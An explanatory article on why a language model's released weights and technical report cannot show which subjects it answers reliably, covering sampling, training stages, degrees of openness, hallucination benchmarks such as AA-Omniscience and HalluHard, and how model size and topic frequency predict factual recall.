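# Why a Language Model's Released Weights and Technical Report Do Not Show Which Topics It Will Handle Reliably

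## What is released with a model, and what topic reliability means

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models, and people ask them factual questions on subjects as different as tax law and organic chemistry. Some developers keep their models on their own servers. Others publish them, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter a copy. These developers usually also publish a long paper about the model.

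The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights and technical report for a model named Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* (Mo and Wu, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the weights went up on the model-hosting site Hugging Face and the technical report on GitHub, along with parts of the code for running the model at scale. Someone who downloads all of it and reads the whole report still cannot list the subjects on which Kimi K3 will be right, and the same is true of other models of this kind. To understand why, a reader needs to know what the files contain and have a definition of "reliable on a topic" that is exact enough to measure.

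### Weights, and how an answer comes out of them

The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes a model's weights as the numerical values that the model learns in training and that determine its output for a given input. ("Parameters" is a slightly wider term, but most people use the two words interchangeably.) The weights work only within an architecture, a plan of calculations that engineers settle beforehand, and the two together determine what the model computes. A downloaded weights file is a list of numbers so long that reading out Kimi K3's at one per second would take nearly 89,000 years.

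*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without a technical background, describes how a model processes text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. Each token has an ID number, which the model replaces with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Tokens that occur in similar contexts have vectors that are close together. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. In each layer, an operation called attention adds some information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, so "bank" has a different vector after "river" than after "deposited money". A small network then transforms each vector separately. Both operations consist largely of multiplication by the weights. After the last layer, the model converts the final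 token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

A single run of the model, from input to probabilities, is called a forward pass. The intermediate values it computes are called activations. The activations change with every input, but the weights stay the same.

A forward pass gives the probability of each possible next token. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as Pr(x_i | x_0, …, x_{i−1}), the probability of token x_i given all the tokens before it. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a special end marker. An answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes.

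The way the software picks each token affects whether the model's factual answers are correct. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the model might give Canberra 70%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10% (invented figures, counting each name as one token). Software that always takes the most probable token will print Canberra every time. Most models run with some randomness, and if the software draws in proportion to these probabilities, three answers in ten will be wrong on average, even though the weights and the question stay the same. The temperature setting, τ, changes the odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to one, so Canberra's probability rises to 91% at τ = 0.5 and falls to 52% at τ = 2. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) reminds policymakers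 that the same input need not produce the same output. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the next answer to the same question will be correct.

### The two stages of training

Training sets the weights, and most of it is pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, through the model. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. The adjustment reduces a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. The text already contains the next token, so nobody has to label anything by hand, and nobody marks the sentences as true or false.

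Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. The model has a knowledge cutoff, the date when data collection stopped. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024.

Later training, or post-training, shapes how the model responds. Developers train it on example questions with good answers, or on pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human raters or, in areas such as mathematics, from a program that checks the result. Fourie and colleagues count fine-tuning and alignment as separate stages after pretraining, whereas Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, group everything after pretraining together. This section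 uses the second, simpler division.

Training the base model takes much longer than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The base model's main run covered 5.5 trillion tokens.

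### What a developer can disclose

A developer can publish or withhold a model's weights separately from its other components, such as code and documentation. OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* therefore describes openness as a spectrum. One developer may publish code but withhold the weights, while another may share the weights with thin documentation or under a restrictive licence.

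Inference code runs a finished model, and training code makes one. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta releases its Llama models with inference code but not training code. Training data means the text itself and the record of how the developer filtered and mixed it. Naming a source reveals little of this. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) gives the example that a developer who names Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, has not disclosed which pages it used or how it processed them before training.

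The technical report is the developer's own account of the model, its training and its test results. It may be a research paper, a model card (a shorter document on the model's purpose, data and scores) or a system card, which often covers safety testing as well. The developer decides what to include and leaves out a good deal.

Users interact with a deployed system, which includes more than the model. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A downloaded model also becomes a system once someone chooses software to run it, a temperature, standing instructions and perhaps a filter or a search tool. So two companies can start from the same weights and offer products that answer differently.

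These layers separate two kinds of release that newspapers and companies often both call "open source". An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, usually without the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares an open-weight release to a cake without the recipe, because the recipient can add icing but can't change the batter. Marcus is a frequent critic of the AI industry and the piece is a polemic, but the distinction is widely accepted. People disagree about which components a model must come with to count as open source, and whether restrictions on use disqualify it, so "fully open" is the safer term.

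*Instella* (2025), a paper on a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, lists some of the problems that arise when a model's training data is not released. Outsiders cannot reproduce the training or study how the composition of the data affects performance, and it is hard for them to check whether test questions slipped into the training text. Being unable to study the data's composition bears most directly on topic reliability, because outsiders cannot tell whether a model has seen ten thousand documents on Swiss inheritance law or only three.

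Some models are fully open. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage, the code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes from a Swiss project with a similar policy. Its training datasets are all open to download, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the final models. Such releases give outsiders much more to investigate, but they would still have to work out from the data, or test, which topics the model handles reliably.

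### Measuring reliability on a topic

Topic reliability means how often a model answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains on questions about one subject. Abstaining means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Whoever writes the test decides what the subject includes, which matters because a figure for "law" may not hold for Swiss inheritance law.

The commonly used scores for topic reliability come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test) designed at the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The models get no search tool or background documents, so the test measures what they can recall from their weights. They are also told to answer only if they are confident. Each response receives one of four grades. One sample question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8"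 is correct. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions. Then:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

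Accuracy is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the percentage of the remaining questions to which it gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues introduced it as the Omniscience Index, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the edition of October 2026, calls it the "Net Score".

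Two models with the same average score can differ in how reliably they handle a given topic. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions on pharmacology and medieval history. Model A gets 90% right in pharmacology and 50% in history, while Model B gets 70% in each. Both average 70%, so a historian who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer B, even though A gets half the history questions wrong. An average sets only a weak lower limit on the score in any one topic. With ten topics of equal size, a model could score 70% by answering every question correctly in seven topics and none in the other three. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If four-fifths of the test were pharmacology, A would score 82% and B would still score 70%, with no change in either model.

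Accuracy also hides what happens on the questions that a model fails. Take two more invented models, each with 50 correct answers to 100 questions on one topic:

| | Correct | Partial | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Model D | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20% | 40 |

C and D are very different products for someone who sees only the answers and cannot check them. Half of C's assertions are true, compared with 50 of D's 60, or 83%.

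The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, not as a share of all answers. A model with 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones has a hallucination rate of 100% because it never abstained, yet its net score is 80. A model that declines every question is useless, but it has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the net score, though they consider such a model unlikely in practice.

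The net score also reflects a judgement about how bad errors are, since it subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is more than the zero for abstaining only when q is above one half. With a penalty of k points for each wrong answer, the break-even probability is k / (1 + k). A hospital pharmacist might reasonably set k at 9 for questions about doses, and a model should then answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. With that penalty, Model D's score falls from 40 to −40, which is lower than the zero a model would get by declining every question.

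## How unevenly models perform across topics

When Jackson and colleagues first ran AA-Omniscience, in November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Law, health and business each had a different top model. A later benchmark, HalluHard, also found wide gaps between subjects, and some evidence that a fact's obscurity matters more than its subject.

### AA-Omniscience in November 2025

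The first edition had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people already use language models heavily and where the work depends on exact facts. Together the six domains account for 44% of US wages. The questions are also divided more finely into 89 sub-topics, such as taxation and Python data libraries.

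An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the weak ones. One draft, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", could describe many cases, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the output of the Bingham Canyon copper mine as too ambiguous. It also tested every question on models from several laboratories to make sure the final set was difficult.

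The models answered without search. Each prompt named the topic and instructed the model to give only the answer or say that it did not know. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the replies because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than the alternatives' grades did. Each model took the test once, but scores barely changed in ten repeat runs on a sample of models.

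Four of the results show how differently models with similar knowledge can behave. The share of wrong answers and the net scores marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | just above 0 |
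| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5, on its "high" reasoning setting, had the same accuracy as Grok 4 but gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but got a higher net score.

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models also had strong subjects; Grok 4 Fast, for example, came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

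Jackson and colleagues present the domain results in a coloured chart, where green marks the highest score in each domain and red the lowest. Readers can use the chart to compare models within a domain such as law, but not to judge whether Claude 4.1 Opus is better at law than at health, because the colours are scaled separately for each domain.

The changes in ranking suggest that at least some models have their own strengths and weaknesses across topics. If the law questions were simply harder than the health questions, every model would do worse in law, but the order of the models would stay roughly the same. However, the colours don't show the margins between models, and some of the leads may be small enough to be luck.

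General capability was a poor guide to factual reliability. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten tests of mathematics, coding, science and other skills. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on that index but badly on AA-Omniscience. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored well below the newest models on most tests, had a higher net score on AA-Omniscience than Kimi K2 Thinking or Grok 4 Fast.

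Anyone can read the number of parameters from an open-weight release. Larger open-weight models tended to have higher accuracy, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than other models of its size and some larger ones. Because parameter count is a single number for the whole model, it cannot distinguish a model that is strong in tax law from one that is strong in anatomy.

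Jackson and colleagues published 600 of their questions, enough for a model's owner to estimate its overall score, but they warned that so few questions would give unreliable results for a single domain or category.

### Scores in 2026

Models improved greatly over the following year, though accuracy and hallucination rates did not always improve together. According to *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (bb.lv, April 2026), a Russian-language news article, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index by three points and had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57%. Its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

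GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those and abstained on the rest, so it was wrong on about 37% of the whole test, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers even though it abstained on a smaller share of the questions it failed to answer correctly than GPT-5 did.

Grok 4.20 had the opposite profile. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that it scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, against 57 for the two leaders, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. Yet its hallucination rate of 22% was the lowest Artificial Analysis had recorded up to then. A very limited model can also have the lowest rate. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard for the same edition, that was MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, at 1%.

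The top net score on that leaderboard was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 one point behind. The best score in November 2025 had been 4.8. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its tests to a newer grading model in August. But that change moved most models' Intelligence Index scores by less than a point, and a 39-point rise is too large to attribute to the new grader.

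Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 keeps the 42 topics but has 3,000 questions, an average of about 71 per topic. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy to distinguish between models, added new questions, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on version 1.1 even though the models have not changed, so the difference between a version 1 score and a version 1.1 score does not measure progress.

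At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Artificial Analysis' figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly.

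A user who can check answers might prefer Fable 5.1, which gives more correct answers. Carbon looks much safer for someone who can't check, because about 93% of its definite answers were right, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. Both figures exclude partial answers.

Artificial Analysis compares models by domain in a chart whose colours are scaled to the best and worst model in each domain. It has a similar chart for programming languages within software engineering. A buyer can use these charts to shortlist models for a domain, but not to see how far a model's score falls between its best domain and its worst.

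### HalluHard: longer answers with citations

AA-Omniscience measures recall of short facts, but people often want a long answer with sources and then ask follow-up questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models under those conditions with 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, academic research and medicine, and 200 in programming. A separate language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so every conversation has three turns.

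Most of the legal questions came from an earlier study of legal research tools, and 50 more were modelled on past California bar exams. A language model wrote the medical questions from published clinical guidelines and the research questions from paper abstracts. Half of those papers had more than 1,000 citations, and half had between 5 and 30.

In law, research and medicine, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge took up to five claims from each answer, searched for the cited sources, and read the full text where it could, including PDFs. A claim failed if the judge could not confirm the reference or if the source did not support the claim. HalluHard's hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that failed, so a true statement with an invented citation counts as a hallucination, which it would not in AA-Omniscience.

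Fan and colleagues used a different method for programming because code rarely comes with citations. The judge checked for invented packages, functions and arguments, and failed the whole response if it found one. To limit the cost, they used 100 of the opening questions in each of the other three fields, which gave up to 1,500 claims per field for each model. In programming they used all 200, which gave 600 responses.

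These are some of the hallucination rates, in per cent, for models that were current at the beginning of 2026:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
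| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 |

Without search, every model that Fan and colleagues tested had a much lower rate in law than in research or medicine. Part of this gap must come from how the questions were put together, so it doesn't establish that language models are better at law than at medicine. One legal question is whether a witness who heard the defendant announce a trip can testify about it, which a model can answer from general rules of evidence. The medical questions depend on what particular guidelines recommend, and many of the research questions depend on papers that few people have cited. The programming column has its own scoring rule, so it can't be compared with the other three.

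Comparing two models within a column avoids both problems. DeepSeek Reasoner and Kimi K2 Thinking are both open-weight models, and their average rates were about three points apart. DeepSeek's rate was 14 points lower in law, and Kimi's was 13 points lower in programming. Those are large differences for samples of this size. A law firm and a software company that looked only at the averages would both have chosen DeepSeek, even though Kimi was the better choice for programming.

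Web search helped a great deal in some subjects and not in others. It cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate in medicine from 85.6% to 29.2%, but GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse with search in law, as did Claude in programming. With search on, Claude's rate was far lower than GPT-5.2 Thinking's in research and medicine but far higher in programming.

The research questions help explain why search has such mixed effects. On these questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The models found real papers more reliably than they described them. Even with search, the cited source did not support about half of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopaedic sources more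 often, and Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between the two models.

How hallucination rates changed over a conversation also varied by subject. In law, they rose from one turn to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later, because the model works from the whole conversation, including its own mistakes. Rates fell in programming, where follow-up questions tended to narrow from building something to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer chances to invent code.

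Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand to test the automated judge. The automated judge's results matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of references, but on only 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. A difference of two or three points between models could therefore easily be noise from the judge, though the gaps of 13 points and more are much less likely to be noise.

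### Obscure facts and invented ones

The main HalluHard results cannot separate the effect of subject from the effect of obscurity, so Fan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions on art, geography, history, science and research papers. For art and research papers, they wrote one set of questions about real but little-known items, such as works by minor artists in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations, and a matching set about artworks and papers that do not exist. Both sets used the same question templates, so they were meant to differ only in whether the items were real.

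Models did better on the invented items, where they more often declined to answer, than on the obscure real ones, where they tended to give a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure painting leaves a faint trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented title leaves no consistent trace. They did not look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

A common way to test a model before relying on it is to ask about a made-up court case or a fictitious drug and see whether it answers "I don't know." A model can pass this test and still give false details about a real case that few people have written about.

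Fan and colleagues also found no clear difference between art and research in this experiment once the questions were equally obscure. This is the best evidence against treating topic as the cause of unreliability, though with 50 questions in each group the experiment could only have detected fairly large differences.

A question's subject can matter to users even if it has no effect of its own on a model's reliability. Medical guidelines, for example, may contain many more obscure facts than introductory contract law, which would make a model less reliable on them. Users seldom know how obscure their question is. A pharmacist can tell that a question is about drug doses, but not how often the answer appeared in the training data.

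### Topics that change which model answers

Whether a model answers a question at all sometimes depends on the subject. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. The net score it published for Fable 5, a record at the time, therefore included answers from both models.

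The handovers varied by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that most handovers in the Intelligence Index occurred on science questions. Another testing firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. It published two sets of scores, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

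The first set is right for readers who want to know what a customer would get from the product, and the second for those who want to know what the customer would get from Fable 5 itself. Neither measures how much Fable 5 knows about biology. The model could know the subject very well and still refuse nearly every question, so a low score in one topic doesn't always mean the model learned it badly. The same complication affects the newer results, since version 1.1 labels the entries for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 "Default Fallback".

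### The objection that the questions are too hard

These benchmarks are difficult by design. AA-Omniscience drops easy questions, and HalluHard concentrates on specialised knowledge. The same generation of models does far better on more ordinary material. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have hallucination rates of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long factual answers, even without web access, and that LongFact covers subjects on which the web has extensive material. OpenAI reports rates from 0.8% to 37.7% in its own tests with browsing off, depending on the model and the test.

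More recent figures from OpenAI are lower still, but the company changed them after publishing them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The earliest copy gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and one from three hours later gave 2%. The same revision lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance.

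The objection is right about the absolute numbers. Suppose 95 of every 100 questions a pharmacist asks are routine, and a model gets 99% of those right. If it gets only half of the five difficult ones right, its overall accuracy is still above 96%. The same model would score 50% on a benchmark made up only of such difficult questions. Both figures are correct, but a pharmacist who sees only the benchmark score will think the model much worse than it is in daily use.

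Using only difficult questions in a test can reveal differences between topics or conceal them. Harder questions reveal differences that would hardly show on an easy test, where nearly every model scores close to 100%. But filtering for difficulty can also remove differences. For example, models might answer 90% of all possible pharmacology questions correctly but only 50% of those on medieval history. If the test's designers remove every question that most models get right, they will discard far more of the pharmacology, and the two subjects may end up with similar scores. Similar scores across topics on a filtered test therefore don't prove that a model is equally good at all of them.

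Differences in difficulty cannot easily explain why one model leads in law and another in health, or why the order of DeepSeek and Kimi reverses between law and programming, because all the models faced the same selection of opening questions. The evidence for uneven performance is strongest for specialist questions, where a professional is most likely to need help and least able to spot an error at a glance.

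### What an English-language test leaves out

All the questions in the first edition of AA-Omniscience were in English, and many of the sources came from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation.

A question's language and the country it concerns can vary independently. A Kenyan accountant may ask about Kenyan tax in English, or about American tax in Swahili. A taxation score based mostly on American and British material may not predict how well a model answers either question, and testing the model on one would not establish how well it answers the other.

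Artificial Analysis tests languages separately with Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of general-knowledge and reasoning questions. It has about 400 multiple-choice questions per language, in languages that include Bangla, Burmese, Swahili and Yoruba. Each question has four options, so a model that picks at random will get about a quarter right. The published score is the share of correct choices. It does not distinguish a wrong choice from a refusal, so it cannot be used to calculate the hallucination rate that AA-Omniscience measures for English.

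## How training makes some topics reliable and others not

A model's weights most strongly encode the facts that appear most often in its pretraining text. They encode rare facts weakly or not at all, and later training affects whether the model guesses or abstains when someone asks about those facts. Researchers can roughly measure each of these effects, but they can't yet predict with much precision how reliably a particular model will handle a single topic.

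### Limited storage

A language model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, rather than keeping each fact in its own slot as a database does. A space with N dimensions has only N directions at right angles to one another, far fewer than the number of concepts in the training text, but many more fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles. The model can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) credits Nelson Elhage and colleagues with demonstrating superposition in toy models in 2022, and cites later work that found it in production models.

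Because the directions for different concepts overlap slightly, retrieving one concept also picks up a little of many others. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 1% for 10,000 dimensions and 0.1% for a million. The model can recall a fact when its signal stands out from this interference. More parameters reduce the interference, and more mentions in the training text strengthen the signal. Smith and colleagues describe this as a simplification, since the total interference also depends on how many other concepts compete and how strong they are.

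In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a model can store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A birthday, one date out of 365, takes about 8.5 bits, and the model also has to store whose birthday it is. By this estimate, the larger Olmo 3 model can hold 64 billion bits in its 32 billion parameters. Its main pretraining run used 5.5 trillion tokens, so it can store about one bit for every 86 tokens. Much of that text repeats itself or follows rules of grammar, which saves space, but the model still has to leave out a lot of the detail.

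Tests on famous books support the idea that size limits memory. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) had models predict the next word in passages from works such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which almost every large training set contains. Since all the models had seen these texts about equally often, differences in their scores mostly reflected their size. A curve fitted to the scores of 19 open-weight models accounted for 95% of the variation in size. But famous books are the easiest material to retain, so a good score on them doesn't show which rarer facts a model has retained.

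Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proved that in an idealised setting, a model making the most efficient use of limited storage produces confident errors rather than leaving blanks. They treat the model as giving each plausible statement a confidence score. They assume that the facts have no pattern, the training data contain no mistakes, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Under the usual training penalty, the best strategy is to give high confidence to every true statement and equally high confidence to a small fraction of the false ones.

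Under their theorem, a model that recognises every fact but also accepts a fraction ε of the falsehoods needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact it accepts about one falsehood in 1,000, and with 20 bits about one in a million. If each fact has a million plausible false versions, a model with 10 bits per fact will still accept about 1,000 of them for every fact.

Guo and Li confirmed the pattern in small models trained on random strings, and in larger models they fine-tuned on artificial ID numbers and real book numbers (ISBNs). The exact figures won't apply to facts in law or medicine, which have more structure than an ISBN. But the storage available for isolated facts may be much smaller than a model's total storage, because grammar and reasoning also use the same weights and do more to reduce the training penalty.

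### Common topics and the long tail

Researchers noticed the effect of frequency before they had a formula for it. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned the person or thing the question was about. The same year, Alex Mallen and colleagues found that models reliably recalled facts from their weights only for popular subjects. Models needed to look up documents for the long tail, the many facts that each appear only a few times in the training data.

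Smith and colleagues combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models, counting variants separately, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics came in six groups, each running from broad to narrow. The education group, for example, started with education itself, with 5.9 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, and ended with school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references.

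A service called SourceVerify looked up each reference and checked its title, authors, year, venue and identifier. A matching detail raised the reference's score and a contradicted one lowered it, with the title and identifier weighted most heavily. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and venue, the wrong year and no identifier scored (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60. Another model, Kimi K2, judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

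Matthew Smith, the lead author, is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so the other four authors handled the comparison with human raters. SourceVerify's ratings matched the human ratings in 94.4% of cases. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, which suggests that the scores are a little too low.

The formula comes from 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. All 16 are "dense", meaning that they use all their parameters for every token:

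quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

- P is the number of parameters, in billions.
- S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data.
- α = 1.48 is the weight on model size, and β = 0.46 is the weight on topic frequency.
- γ = −5.19 is a constant.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts any number z into one between 0 and 1.

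Take climate change, with 1,222,665 works, and a model with 8 billion parameters. The logarithms are 6.09 and 0.90, so z = 1.48 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 6.09 − 5.19 = −1.06, and the predicted quality is 0.26. Here are the predictions for the same topic and a rare one, biometric voter registration, which has 171 works:

| | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.26 | 0.81 |
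| Biometric voter registration | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The large model does better on the rare topic than the small model does on the common one. A tenfold increase in parameters raises z as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works. The 405-billion-parameter model needs a topic with about 800 works to score 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter model would need about 240 million, far more than any of the 24 topics has.

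Small models made more mistakes in their references, and some gave very few distinct ones. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models also recalled less famous works. Among correct references, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B version.

Increasing a model's size closes the gap between topics only slowly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested whose size is public, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are so far outside the range of models used to fit the formula that they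 are best read as meaning many times larger than any model tested.

### How well the formula predicts one topic

Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in scores across the 16 models and 24 topics, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%. Within a single family of models, such as Meta's Llama, Smith and colleagues report that the two together explain 74–94%. They treat these higher figures as descriptive because each family has only three to six models, and a straight line will often pass close to three points.

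The other 40% matters a lot to someone who wants to know about one topic. In the middle third of the predictions, actual scores had a standard deviation of 0.18 around the formula's predictions. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of topics with a predicted score of 0.5 will actually score between 0.32 and 0.68, and about one in twenty will score below 0.14 or above 0.86. Some of this scatter is measurement noise, because each score is based on at most ten references.

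Some of the formula's error reflects real differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode off, averaged 0.05, yet the formula gives the same prediction for both. Even within the Llama family, two models with 70 billion parameters averaged 0.61 and 0.45. Such models differ in training data and methods in ways that P and S don't capture.

In 37 of the 38 models, quality tended to be higher on topics with more works, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. The exception was Grok 3, at −0.04, and the correlation for DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 0.02. Smith and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's low correlation to a ceiling effect, because the model got nearly all its references right whatever the topic. Ranking topics by S may therefore become less informative for the strongest models, even though their few weak topics still matter to users.

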